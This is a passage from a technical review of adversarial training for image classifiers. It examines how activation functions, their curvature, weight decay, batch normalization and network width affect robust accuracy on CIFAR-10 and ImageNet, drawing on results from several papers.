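They also suggested that CIFAR-10 networks prefer activations with no negative outputs, since ReLU and Softplus beat every other function on the ResNet-18. The evidence is weaker than it looks because ELU, CELU, SELU (a rescaled relative of ELU) and tanh all ran with a tenth of ReLU's weight decay, as the higher value made them much worse. That leaves only Leaky ReLU and GELU as fair comparisons. Leaky ReLU was a third of a point behind, and on Gowal and colleagues' larger network it was slightly ahead. SiLU and GELU also have negative outputs. SiLU was the best function on that larger network, and GELU was second best once the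 training set included the extra images.

### Weight decay and batch normalization

Weight decay shrinks a network's parameters slightly at every update, to stop them from growing large and fitting the training images too closely. In adversarial training it matters far more than the choice of activation. Pang and colleagues raised it from 1 × 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁴ on a ReLU WRN-34-10, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 46.4% to 52.2%. Replacing ReLU with Softplus on the same network added half a point. If two activations need different amounts of weight decay, a comparison at one fixed value can easily rank them wrongly. Gowal and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁴ for every activation, which had performed best in their sweep with the default ReLU network.

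Huang and colleagues instead tried 1, 2 and 5 × 10⁻⁴ for each activation. The best value differed between functions and was generally on the higher side. In their experiments, smooth activations worked properly only when some batch-normalization parameters were exempt from weight decay.

A batch-normalization layer takes the values in each channel, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. It then applies two learned parameters, a scale γ and a shift β:

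z = γ · (x − mean) / (standard deviation) + β

In the Wide ResNets of these experiments, z goes straight into the activation function, so the scale γ determines how far the activation's inputs spread around zero. Weight decay pulls both γ and β towards zero. At Huang and colleagues' basic settings and the highest decay they tried, it would halve a parameter about every 1,400 updates, or three and a half passes through the training images, if the loss gradient did not counteract it.

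Huang and colleagues don't explain why the exemption matters, but the shapes of the functions suggest a reason. For any positive c, ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z). If weight decay shrinks γ and β together, a ReLU unit's output is therefore only multiplied by a constant, and later layers can easily compensate. But a smooth function is nearly a straight line close to zero, so shrinking its inputs removes much of its nonlinearity. SiLU's slope runs from 0.07 to 0.93 for inputs between −1 and 1, but only from 0.45 to 0.55 for inputs between −0.1 and 0.1, where ReLU's slope still switches between 0 and 1. A SiLU network with small scales is therefore close to linear and would fit its training images badly.

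This explanation would account for some of the odd results above. ELU and tanh are even closer to linear than SiLU near zero, with slopes between 0.90 and 1 over the same small interval, and CELU equals ELU at its usual setting. Pang and colleagues could not train networks with these functions well at 5 × 10⁻⁴. SELU fits the explanation less well, because it has a corner at zero and stays nonlinear at any scale, although its two slopes differ by less than ReLU's do. The explanation also predicts the order of the training errors in Xie and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, where SiLU fitted the training data worse than ReLU, and ELU fitted it worse still.

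The same reasoning might explain why Softplus gained in two of the studies and lost in the other. Pang and colleagues took their activation settings from the ImageNet experiments of Xie and colleagues, so their Softplus was probably the sharpened version with α = 10. Its slope rises from 0.27 to 0.73 between −0.1 and 0.1, which should make it much less vulnerable to small inputs. Gowal and colleagues don't mention sharpening theirs. Sharpness may also affect robustness in other ways, which *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* examines.

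All this remains a conjecture, because none of the four groups reports how large the scales became in its trained networks. It also can't fully explain the results. Gowal and colleagues describe one global weight decay and mention no exemption, yet SiLU gained in their experiment. Huang and colleagues used suitable weight decay for each function, but the smooth functions still didn't beat ReLU in most cases under basic training. Suitable weight decay seems to remove a disadvantage of smooth functions, but not to make them better than ReLU.

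### Longer training and more data

SiLU did clearly beat ReLU on CIFAR-10 once Huang and colleagues switched from their basic training recipe to their advanced one. The advanced recipe ran for 400 epochs instead of 100 and used weight averaging, which means evaluating a running average of the network's weights rather than the final weights. The recipes also differ in batch size, learning rate, type of momentum and the length of the attack steps, so the comparison doesn't show which change made the difference. Huang and colleagues still kept ReLU in the residual block they recommend.

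The extra images in Gowal and colleagues' experiment had a similar effect. They raised SiLU's lead from 0.60 to 1.13 points and turned GELU's deficit of 0.14 into a lead of 0.96. Training with the extra images also lasted longer, the equivalent of 400 passes through CIFAR-10 instead of 200.

Longer training alone is unlikely to be the cause. For a ReLU network without extra images, going from 200 to 400 epochs lowered robust accuracy by 0.6 points, because adversarial training on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images soon starts to overfit. Robust accuracy on new images then falls while accuracy on the training images keeps rising. With the extra images, the same increase in epochs raised robust accuracy by a point. Weight averaging also helps, keeping robust accuracy near its peak for about 25 epochs when it would otherwise soon drop. Both experiments thus combined long training with something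 that counteracts overfitting.

One possible explanation is that SiLU and GELU help a network fit perturbed images, which improves robustness only when overfitting is not the main obstacle. ImageNet, with well over a million training images, would then be the most favourable case. Two results count against this explanation. Softplus and ELU fell further behind ReLU when Gowal and colleagues added images, so the benefit doesn't extend to smooth functions in general. And on ImageNet, longer training improved the fit of Xie and colleagues' ReLU network but made it less robust.

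### Later and less standard tests

In *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness*, Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2025) compared eleven activations on CIFAR-10, seven of them smooth. They trained each with three kinds of PGD examples and two learning-rate schedules, 66 combinations in all. ReLU usually did best. Most alternatives could beat it on clean or robust accuracy, but none beat it on both.

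Dang and colleagues, however, ranked the activations by accuracy under the fast gradient sign method, a weak attack that takes a single step as long as the perturbation limit. In Bai and colleagues' ImageNet results, GELU's lead over ReLU grew with the strength of the test attack. If the same happens on CIFAR-10, a one-step test understates the advantage of smooth activations. Dang and colleagues' method also adds random noise to the test images, which would make it ineligible for RobustBench. Their result agrees with the other CIFAR-10 studies that ReLU is hard to beat, but it can't show that ReLU would win against a strong attack.

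The same paper covers federated learning, in which many devices train a shared network without pooling their data. The difficulty was that devices held different classes of image, and letting them share 40% of the data raised robust accuracy from about 25% to 54.8%. Dang and colleagues compared activations only in centralized training, so the federated results don't show which function to use.

Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, tested SiLU in a task where mistakes accumulate. They trained a small convolutional network of 440,000 parameters to predict the curvature of the road from a car's camera, then let it steer in a simulator. The networks with SiLU left the road more often than the baseline, although on ImageNet SiLU had improved clean accuracy along with robustness. The driving score measures how much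 adversarial training harms normal performance, not accuracy under attack. The different result is not surprising, because the network was far smaller than any of the image classifiers above and predicted a number instead of a class. At large perturbation limits, no network could drive safely, whatever its activation or architecture.

### Was the weak training attack responsible?

If a smooth activation mainly improves the weight updates, it should keep a lead of a few points even when the training attack is strong. But with ten-step training on CIFAR-10, the largest lead is about 1.5 points. Taken alone, this result suggests that most of the nine-point gain on ImageNet came from the one-step attack used in training.

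But one-step training on CIFAR-10 did not produce a large gain either, even though a single step is a very poor training attack on this dataset. Gowal and colleagues measured 33.5% robust accuracy for a ReLU network trained with one step, 47.8% with two and 50.8% with ten, whereas on ImageNet a second step had added only 0.6 points. If smooth activations worked mainly by giving a weak attack better gradients, they should have helped much more on CIFAR-10. Yet Xie and colleagues gained at most 2.3 points there, and SiLU did worse than ReLU. This argument is not conclusive, because a network trained with one step may learn to mask its gradients from that step, a failure that better gradients don't cure. Still, the training attack is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the datasets.

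On current evidence, smooth activations are most likely to help when the network is small for its task, when training data are plentiful or weight averaging limits overfitting, and when weight decay is chosen to suit the activation. SiLU is the safest choice under those conditions, but there is little reason to replace ReLU when training on CIFAR-10 with a short, basic recipe.

The reasons behind these conditions are mostly untested. None of the experiments discussed so far trains ReLU and a smooth function on ImageNet against the same multi-step attack, a comparison that would separate the effect of the dataset from that of the attack. None of the CIFAR-10 studies repeated Xie and colleagues' backward-pass experiment, so it is unclear whether SiLU's remaining one-point advantage on CIFAR-10 comes from better gradients or from the different function the network computes. The batch-normalization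 conjecture would be easier to check, by repeating the one-step SiLU run with γ and β exempt from weight decay and seeing whether the extra training error disappears.

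## Is smoothness or curvature the property that matters?

Smoothness is a poor guide to which activation functions work well on CIFAR-10. SiLU and ELU are both smooth, but SiLU often beats ReLU, while ELU usually does worse than ReLU. Later work has looked at how sharply a function bends, usually measured by activation curvature, max |σ''|, the largest absolute value of the second derivative. It is 0.25 for Softplus, 0.5 for SiLU, 0.80 for GELU and 1 for ELU. ReLU has no second derivative at its corner, but researchers treat its curvature as infinite because smooth functions have ever higher curvature as they approach ReLU.

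Using this measure, one group links low curvature to less overfitting, but another finds the best robustness at curvatures between 4 and 10, several times higher than in any standard smooth function.

### Does low curvature reduce overfitting?

The argument for low curvature comes from Singla, Singla and colleagues, in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021). They start with a two-layer network that has a single output, f(x) = w₂ᵀσ(W₁x). Its Hessian with respect to the image, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the gradient changes as the pixels change, is

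W₁ᵀ diag( σ''(W₁x) ⊙ w₂ ) W₁

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Every term contains σ'', so an activation that bends gently tends to give a small Hessian. If everything else stays the same, a smaller largest eigenvalue means that an attacker needs a larger perturbation to change the answer. The group offers this as an intuition, not a proof.

They then trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs against ten-step PGD. The table gives robust accuracy under PGD. The last column shows results with early stopping, which selects the weights from the epoch that did best on held-out images. LiSHT is x · tanh(x), and Mish is x · tanh(log(1 + eˣ)).

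| Activation | Curvature | Training images, end of training | Test images, end of training | Test images, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | infinite | 82.46% | 49.25% | 51.06% |
| LiSHT | 2 | 92.27% | 47.21% | 50.31% |
| GELU | 0.80 | 65.45% | 49.31% | 50.15% |
| Mish | 0.64 | 57.00% | 49.18% | 49.62% |
| SiLU | 0.5 | 56.15% | 48.91% | 49.41% |

The gap between training and test accuracy is 33 points for ReLU and 7 for SiLU, almost entirely because SiLU fitted the training images much less closely. SiLU did no better on new images. With early stopping, ReLU was 1.65 points ahead. On CIFAR-100, SiLU finished training at 24.3% and ReLU at 18.8%, but early stopping brought both to almost 26%. Low curvature is thus mainly a substitute for early stopping, though a convenient one, because clean accuracy often keeps improving late in training.

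A second experiment varied the sharpness of Swish, x · s(βx), whose curvature is β/2. The curvatures tested were 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5. As curvature increased, robust accuracy on the training images rose from 47.0% to 89.2%, and final robust accuracy on the test images rose from 45.2% to 50.6%. The sharpest function overfitted the most but was still the most robust. With early stopping, it beat ReLU by 0.33 points.

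The regularizing effect does not require smoothness. Singla and colleagues also trained networks with Leaky ReLU, which is not smooth. With a slope of 0.5 for negative inputs, training accuracy under attack was 52.7% and test accuracy 48.7%, much like SiLU's. Both functions are closer to a straight line than ReLU is, and a network built from nearly linear units is less able to fit its training images.

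The regularizing effect may also depend on the training recipe. In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) trained a ResNet-18 with SiLU, Mish and GELU, and all three fitted the training images better than ReLU. Robust accuracy on training images was 94.4% for SiLU and 89.3% for ReLU. By the end of training, SiLU had lost 6.3 points from its early-stopping accuracy and ReLU had lost 8.2. They tested on 1,000 images, which gives each accuracy a standard error of about 1.6 points, and concluded that these activations did not significantly change overfitting. They also report a weight decay of 0.005, ten times what Singla and colleagues used. This counts against the conjecture that strong weight decay pushes smooth networks towards linearity through their batch-normalization scales, at least as a general rule, because SiLU should then have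 fitted worse here.

Another problem with the intuition behind low curvature is that the size of the gradient may matter more. *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2022) penalized curvature directly in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 without adversarial examples. The penalty cut the network's curvature, measured as the size of its input Hessian divided by the size of its gradient, from 271 to 70. Accuracy under a weak attack, with perturbations of total length at most 0.1, rose only from 37.6% to 39.7%. Penalizing the gradient alone raised it to 61.1%, and using both penalties raised it to 63.4%.

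### What shape does training choose?

Instead of comparing fixed shapes, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *Parameterizing Activation Functions for Adversarial Robustness*, let adversarial training adjust the activation. They gave Softplus and SiLU a trainable sharpness α, with one value shared by the whole network. They also designed a function with two trainable numbers, PSSiLU:

PSSiLU(x) = x · ( s(αx) − β ) / (1 − β)

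A positive β makes the output positive for strongly negative inputs. The design came from tests on ordinarily trained networks. In those tests, high but finite curvature and positive outputs for negative inputs both improved resistance to weak attacks.

For adversarial training, Dai and colleagues used ten-step PGD on CIFAR-10, with and without six million synthetic images. AutoAttack gave these robust accuracies:

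| Activation | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18, synthetic data | WRN-28-10 | WRN-28-10, synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 44.58% | 53.67% | 45.98% | 59.27% |
| Softplus | 44.64% | 49.41% | 44.41% | 49.14% |
| Softplus, trainable α | 44.48% | 56.78% | 46.68% | 60.94% |
| SiLU | 46.78% | 54.07% | 47.51% | 55.10% |
| SiLU, trainable α | 45.45% | 55.20% | 47.03% | 60.37% |
| PSSiLU | 44.70% | 58.21% | 48.26% | 61.96% |

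With synthetic data, a trainable α raised WRN-28-10's robust accuracy by 11.8 points for Softplus and 5.3 for SiLU. Training made both functions sharper and more like ReLU. Without synthetic data, trainable SiLU did slightly worse than fixed SiLU. That fits the overfitting results above, since a sharper function fits the training set more closely, which helps only if there are enough images.

More data doesn't reliably favour SiLU at its standard sharpness. On WRN-28-10, the fixed SiLU fell 4.2 points behind ReLU with synthetic data, and was slightly behind, at 54.8% against 55.5%, when Dai and colleagues added 500,000 real images instead. Gowal and colleagues, however, found SiLU 1.1 points ahead on the same architecture with a similar number of extra images.

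PSSiLU's lead over the other functions is harder to interpret. Dai and colleagues penalized β to keep it small, and it ended up at zero, which reduces PSSiLU to SiLU with a trainable α. Yet with synthetic data PSSiLU scored higher than the simpler function, by 3.0 points on ResNet-18 and 1.6 points on WRN-28-10. They suggest that the extra parameter led training to a better solution. The difference could also be chance, because they trained each network once and chose the epoch by test accuracy. Either way, networks with the same kind of activation differed by up to three points, so a gap of that size is weak evidence that one shape is better than another.

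Positive outputs for negative inputs did not help under adversarial training. Leaky ReLU with a trainable slope learned to produce them, but with synthetic data it only matched ReLU on ResNet-18 and scored half a point lower on WRN-28-10.

### Is there a best range of curvature?

Yu, Su and Zhu, in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026), varied curvature much more finely, using three families of functions, each with an adjustable α. The first is Softplus, and each later family is x times the derivative of the previous one.

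| Family | Formula | Peak curvature |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | (1/α) · log(1 + e^(αx)) | α/4 |
| β = 1 | x · s(αx) | α/2 |
| β = 2 | x · s(αx) + αx² · s(αx) · (1 − s(αx)) | α |

They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for every whole-number α from 1 to 50 in each family and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack. The three families gave different curves when plotted against α, but the curves nearly coincided when plotted against peak curvature, up to a curvature of about 15. Robustness rose until a curvature of about 4, stayed highest between 4 and 10, and then declined. With the β = 1 family, they found the same pattern on WRN-28-10, on CIFAR-100 and with the training methods TRADES, DKL (which modifies the divergence term in TRADES) and DAJAT (which adds strong image augmentation).

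The next table compares functions on a ResNet-18 trained with DAJAT on CIFAR-10.

| Activation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 85.23% | 51.37% | infinite |
| Leaky ReLU (slope 0.01) | 84.52% | 51.24% | infinite |
| ELU | 78.39% | 43.11% | 1.0 |
| GELU | 84.88% | 51.69% | 0.798 |
| Mish | 82.63% | 48.75% | 0.64 (the paper lists 0.362) |
| SiLU | 82.53% | 48.08% | 0.5 |
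| β = 0, tuned | 86.65% | 54.57% | 7 |
| β = 1, tuned | 87.24% | 54.79% | 7 |
| β = 2, tuned | 86.08% | 54.49% | 7 |

The paper's curvature value for Mish is wrong. Mish has the form x · g(x), so its second derivative at zero is 2g'(0). Here g(x) = tanh(log(1 + eˣ)), and g'(0) = ½ · (1 − tanh²(log 2)). Since tanh(log 2) is exactly 0.6, the second derivative is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. The correction slightly helps the paper's argument, because it puts Mish between SiLU and GELU in curvature, which is also where it falls in robust accuracy. ELU remains an exception, with a higher curvature than any of these three and by far the lowest robustness, so peak curvature can't be the only property of the shape that matters.

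Yu, Su and Zhu trained each setting only once. If the standard deviation between runs was about 0.25 points, as it was for Gowal and colleagues, picking the best of a dozen single runs would overstate robust accuracy by about 0.4 points, far less than the 3.4-point lead over ReLU. The many neighbouring settings also partly make up for the missing repeats. The limits of 4 and 10 are much less certain. The evidence for the upper limit comes mainly from two families, because the β = 0 family has a curvature of only 12.5 at α = 50.

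Earlier experiments agree that the best function is sharper than SiLU, but they show smaller gains. Swish at a curvature of 5 gave Singla and colleagues only 0.33 points over ReLU with early stopping. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RCR-AF*, an earlier paper from the same group, reported 51.96% for their new function and 49.82% for ReLU on a ResNet-18. The function is

(1/α) · log(1 + e^(−αx)) + x

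which is algebraically the same as the β = 0 family, except that they clip x to a fixed range first. The best result came at α = 36, a curvature of 9. There the clipping limits inputs to about ±1.85, so the gain may not come from curvature alone. The comparison also pits the best of the single runs across values of α against the best of three runs for ReLU.

Yu and colleagues explained the benefit using Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of functions can fit random labels. Their upper bound on this complexity falls as α grows, so the bound alone does not explain why an intermediate α would work best. In ordinary training, clean accuracy peaked at α = 43 and declined noticeably beyond 50, a decline they attributed to underfitting.

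ImageNet results suggest the opposite. Xie and colleagues used a sharpened Softplus with a curvature of 2.5 in a ResNet-50. That is much closer to the proposed range than SiLU's 0.5, yet SiLU was 3.9 points more robust. They trained against a one-step attack, so the attack, the dataset or both may explain the disagreement. Nobody in this line of work has tested a curvature between 4 and 10 on ImageNet, so the evidence for that range comes only from CIFAR.

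### Does a flatter loss explain the range?

Yu, Su and Zhu explain the optimum using a second Hessian, that of the loss with respect to the weights. Its entries describe the curvature of the loss as the weights change, and researchers often associate a flat loss with better performance on new data.

The derivation is simplest for one hidden layer. Let unit i compute the weighted sum zᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ + bᵢ. The output is f = Σᵢ vᵢσ(zᵢ) + c, and the loss is ½(f − y)². Differentiating once with respect to a hidden weight gives

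∂L/∂wᵢⱼ = (f − y) · vᵢ · σ'(zᵢ) · xⱼ

Both f and σ' depend on that weight, so the second derivative has two terms:

∂²L/∂wᵢⱼ² = ( vᵢ · σ'(zᵢ) · xⱼ )² + (f − y) · vᵢ · σ''(zᵢ) · xⱼ²

The first term depends on the activation's slope and is never negative. The second term is proportional to σ'' and to the prediction error f − y. It is often large in adversarial training because errors stay high. It can have either sign, so a larger σ'' may raise or lower the total.

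The formula does not predict a best range. In all three families the slope rises from 0 to 1 overall, so the total area under σ'' is always 1. Doubling α doubles the height of the peak and halves its width, so fewer inputs fall within the bend, but each of those contributes more. Once the bend is narrow compared with the spread of inputs, the average contribution over many images need not grow with α.

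The paper's extension to deep networks also leaves out some terms. It assumes that an earlier unit affects the gradient at a later unit only through the later unit's input. With three or more hidden layers, the earlier unit also affects that gradient through the other units in the later unit's layer, because they change the layers above.

The evidence for the mechanism is therefore mostly empirical. Yu, Su and Zhu found that the root mean square of the Hessian's diagonal entries was lowest at curvatures between 4 and 10, but they used networks trained without attacks. Flatness of the clean loss is only weakly related to robustness. Stutz and colleagues found that it had a correlation of 0.27 with the loss under attack on test images, compared with 0.85 for flatness of the adversarial loss.

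The measure also depends on the size of the weights. When Stutz and colleagues doubled the convolutional weights of a trained network, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian fell from 1,990 to 505, but the predictions stayed essentially the same because batch normalization cancelled the rescaling. Halving the weights raised the eigenvalue to 7,936, again with no effect on robustness. Averaging over the number of parameters, as Yu, Su and Zhu do, does not remove this dependence, so the low values between 4 and 10 could partly reflect differences in weight size.

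The same networks lost clean accuracy when curvature fell below about 4. Too little curvature therefore hurts ordinary training as well, and some of the benefit of a sharper function is unrelated to attacks.

### Can a network change its own curvature?

Changing α only rescales the function. For the β = 1 family,

x · s(αx) = SiLU(αx) / α

The same holds for the other two families. Differentiating twice shows that rescaling multiplies the curvature by α, so a single family includes every curvature even though all its members have the same shape.

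A SiLU network can compute the same function of the image as a network with any other α, except for a small effect from the tiny constant that batch normalization adds to avoid dividing by zero. Multiplying a batch-normalization layer's scale and shift by α supplies the factor α inside SiLU, and the weights after the activation can supply the factor 1/α. In a ResNet-18, some activations follow the addition of a shortcut, but the rescaling still works if every signal along the shortcuts is α times larger and the last layer divides by α.

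Therefore, max |σ''| does not limit what these networks can represent, and its effect must come from how training starts and proceeds. This is an inference from the definitions and does not appear in the papers above. Srinivas and colleagues come closest. Their bound on a network's curvature combines the curvature of each activation with the slopes of the layers before it, so they penalized the batch-normalization scale as well as the sharpness of Softplus.

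There are three places where α can matter:

- **Initialization.** Batch normalization usually starts with a scale of 1 and a shift of 0, so in a Wide ResNet the activation's inputs begin with a standard deviation of 1. Most of the change in SiLU's slope takes place between −1 and 1, a range that holds about 68% of normally distributed inputs. At α = 14, which gives a curvature of 7, the same change takes place between −0.07 and 0.07, and only about 6% of inputs fall there. The tuned network starts out with units that behave almost like ReLU.
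- **Optimization.** To imitate α = 14, a SiLU network has to make its scales 14 times larger. The gradient for each enlarged scale is 14 times smaller, and a step of a given size also changes it 14 times less in relative terms. With plain gradient descent, the effective scale moves 14² = 196 times more slowly.
- **Weight decay.** If weight decay applies to the scales, the penalty on them is also 196 times larger. Exempting them, as Huang and colleagues did, removes this cost.

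The results from Dai and colleagues fit this inference well. Their WRN-28-10 with ordinary SiLU could represent everything the version with a trainable α could, yet the trainable version was 5.3 points more robust with synthetic data. Unless that gain was chance, it must have come from training. A single shared α changes every layer at once, whereas with ordinary SiLU thousands of separate scales would have to grow to get the same effect.

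The identity also means that a curvature range of 4 to 10 can be interpreted only relative to the spread of the inputs. A curvature of 7 is a sharp bend when that spread is about 1. If the inputs are ten times as spread out, SiLU acts like a function with a curvature of 5. A rule that applied across networks would have to multiply curvature by the spread of the inputs, and none of these groups reports that spread after adversarial training.

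Rescaling leaves ReLU unchanged. The tuned functions look close to ReLU, yet they beat it by about three points in the 2026 experiments. Smoothness therefore seems to have an effect that curvature alone doesn't explain. A small rounded region may be enough to give attacks and weight updates better gradients, while the rest of the function keeps ReLU's ability to fit the data.

An experiment could separate the three effects by training a SiLU network from an initialization rescaled to match α = 14, with the learning rates and weight decay of the affected parameters adjusted accordingly. Apart from rounding and batch normalization's small constant, that network should train exactly like the α = 14 network. Removing the adjustments one at a time would show which of them accounts for the gain in robustness.

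## Does a wider network become more robust?

Wider networks usually are more robust, but the gain shrinks quickly as width increases and depends partly on retuning the training objective. In *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained 34-layer Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and chose the best TRADES weight for each width. Raising the widening factor k from 1 to 5 added 7.6 points of robust accuracy. Raising it from 5 to 10, which roughly quadruples the parameter count, added only 0.8 points.

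### Why perturbed images need a larger network

Mądry and colleagues gave the original argument that robustness requires more capacity. A robust classifier has to give the same answer for every permitted perturbation of an image, so the entire small cube of inputs around that image has to lie on the correct side of the decision boundary. A straight line may separate two sets of points even though no straight line separates the cubes around them. The boundary then has to bend between the cubes, and a small network may be unable to represent such a complicated shape.

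The experiment used MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The smallest network had convolutional layers with 2 and 4 filters and a hidden layer of 64 units, and each larger network doubled all three. The small networks could learn to classify digits in ordinary training, but they gave the same class for every image when trained against PGD attacks that could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) read from the published plot that accuracy under attack jumped from about 10%, the chance level, to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters, and reached about 95% at around 3 million.

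A small network may collapse to one class because it cannot get a lower training loss than it would by ignoring the image. A network that gives each digit a probability of 1/10 has a loss of log 10 ≈ 2.3 on every image, whatever the attacker does. A network that separates the clean digits but has a boundary within the attack's reach can give a high probability to the wrong digit when the image is perturbed, and its worst-case loss can be higher than 2.3.

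As capacity increased, the networks also reached a lower loss on the perturbed training images. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues compared a standard ResNet with one ten times as wide. The wider network reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% under PGD-20. But a lower training loss doesn't guarantee robustness on new images, because adversarial training overfits easily. The capacity argument explains why a network can be too small, but we can't use it to predict how much an already large network gains from more width.

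### Clean accuracy and perturbation stability

Wu and colleagues split robust accuracy into two parts. An image counts as robustly classified only if the network classifies it correctly and no permitted perturbation changes the predicted class. They define perturbation stability as the share of images that meet the second condition, whether or not the prediction is right.

The two parts correspond to the two terms of a general training objective:

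L(clean) + β · max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of [ L(perturbed) − L(clean) ]

At β = 1 the clean terms cancel, which leaves the standard objective of Mądry and colleagues. Replacing the difference in brackets with the Kullback–Leibler divergence gives TRADES. (Wu and colleagues write the weight as λ.)

They trained each TRADES network three times and tested it with PGD-20. The table gives their averages for three of the six weights they tried. The last column is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy, which is the share of correct answers that remain correct under attack.

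| TRADES weight β | Widening factor k | Clean accuracy | Perturbation stability | Robust accuracy | Correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 76.26% | 69.33% | 47.81% | 62.7% |
| 6 | 5 | 84.44% | 68.27% | 54.45% | 64.5% |
| 6 | 10 | 84.90% | 67.25% | 54.18% | 63.8% |
| 12 | 1 | 72.29% | 73.33% | 47.87% | 66.2% |
| 12 | 5 | 81.59% | 72.00% | 55.61% | 68.2% |
| 12 | 10 | 83.59% | 70.18% | 55.98% | 67.0% |
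| 18 | 1 | 70.13% | 74.63% | 47.02% | 67.0% |
| 18 | 5 | 79.97% | 73.77% | 55.43% | 69.3% |
| 18 | 10 | 82.21% | 72.04% | 56.43% | 68.6% |

At every weight β, wider networks had higher clean accuracy and lower stability. At β = 6, the usual setting, widening the network from k = 1 to k = 10 raised clean accuracy by 8.6 points and lowered stability by 2.1 points. Robust accuracy rose by 6.4 points, but all of that gain came before k = 5. Wu and colleagues concluded that wider networks are more vulnerable to perturbation and that extra width can even reduce robust accuracy.

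The numbers support a weaker conclusion. Stability minus robust accuracy is the share of images that a network classifies wrongly both with and without an attack. At β = 6, this share fell from 21.5% at k = 1 to 13.1% at k = 10, and this drop of 8.4 points more than accounts for the loss of stability. Correct answers became slightly more likely to survive the attack, as the last column shows.

Higher accuracy may itself lower measured stability. PGD alters an image to move the network's prediction away from the correct label, which does little to change a prediction that is already wrong. About 91% of the misclassified images counted as stable at k = 1 and 87% at k = 10, compared with less than two thirds of the correctly classified ones. If Wu and colleagues used the same attack to measure stability, as their description suggests, a network that corrects some of its mistakes will usually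 score lower on stability.

Under the standard objective, however, correct answers also became less stable. At β = 1, the share of correct answers that survived attack fell from 62.1% at k = 1 to 58.5% at k = 10. Robust accuracy still rose by 2.1 points because clean accuracy rose by 8.3 points.

The evidence that extra width can reduce robust accuracy is weak. At β = 6, the k = 5 network was 0.3 points ahead of the k = 10 network under PGD-20, but the standard deviation across the wider network's three runs was 0.4. Wu and colleagues also tested both networks with FAB, Square Attack and C&W, which targets the difference between class scores, and the wider network led by 0.6 to 0.9 points under all three. On CIFAR-100, k = 5 again led slightly under PGD, while k = 10 led under the other attacks. Doubling the width at a fixed β therefore seems to have improved robustness slightly, although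 the PGD-20 results did not show it.

### Raising the weight with width

The study found that wider networks need a larger TRADES weight. The best weight was 9 at k = 1, 12 at k = 5 and 18 at k = 10. The exact values for the two narrower networks are uncertain because their robust accuracy hardly changed across several neighbouring weights. The widest network was much more sensitive to the weight, and raising it from 6 to 18 improved robust accuracy from 54.2% to 56.4%.

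Under the standard objective, raising the weight β from 1 to 2 increased the widest network's robust accuracy from 50.1% to 55.8% and lowered its clean accuracy by only 0.2 points. The best value may be higher, since 2 was the largest value tried with this objective.

Searching for the weight on a large network is expensive, so Wu and colleagues proposed a rule called Width Adjusted Regularization. It has three steps:

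1. Tune β on a very narrow network, and record the ratio ζ of the clean loss to the robustness penalty at the end of training. In their example k was 0.5, the best β was 6 and ζ was 30.
2. Train the wide network, computing the same ratio as training goes on.
3. After each computation, change β by 0.1 · (ζ − current ratio), and never let it fall below zero.

A wide network fits clean images easily, so its clean loss falls and the ratio drops below ζ. The rule then raises β until the penalty shrinks enough to bring the ratio back to ζ. For k = 10, the rule ended at β = 16.4, close to the 18 that the manual search found, and the network reached 56.5% accuracy under PGD-20. The procedure took 50 GPU hours, compared with 192 for the manual search.

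The gain from retuning is smaller under attacks other than PGD. In a comparison of one k = 10 network at each weight, raising the weight from 6 to 18 added 2.1 points under PGD, 1.4 under FAB, 0.6 under C&W and 0.4 under Square Attack. Under AutoAttack, the network trained with the rule scored 54.7%, compared with 53.1% for the original TRADES network of the same size. Wu and colleagues also changed the learning-rate schedule to reduce overfitting, so the larger weight may not explain all of that difference.

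The best weight β also depends on the rest of the training method. With adversarial weight perturbation, which perturbs the network's weights as well as the images during training, a k = 10 network did best at β = 12, but it gained only 0.3 points over β = 6 and did worse at β = 18. A study that compares widths at one fixed β can therefore underestimate the benefit of width, by an amount that depends on the method.

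Width continued to help when there was more data. With 500,000 extra unlabelled images and the adjustment rule, doubling k from 10 to 20 in a 28-layer network raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 60.0% to 61.8%. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* covers how robust accuracy scales over a much larger range of sizes.

### Local Lipschitzness

Wu and colleagues explain the loss of stability through local Lipschitzness, which measures how fast the loss can change near an image. For attacks that change each pixel value by at most ε, local Lipschitzness is the largest sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries anywhere in the permitted region. If that maximum is Λ, such an attack can raise the loss by at most ε · Λ, so a small Λ keeps the robustness penalty small.

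For a fully connected ReLU network with H layers of m units, they prove that the length of the input gradient near an image is at most of order √(mH). They use this to explain why wider networks are less stable. But this is only an upper bound, which can grow with width even if the gradient doesn't.

The proof also assumes conditions very unlike those in the experiments. The weights must stay close to their random starting values, and the perturbation can't be longer than a small constant divided by H⁶ · (log m)³. With 34 layers, H⁶ is about 1.5 billion. The limit is therefore far smaller than 1.7, the length of the perturbation when an attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

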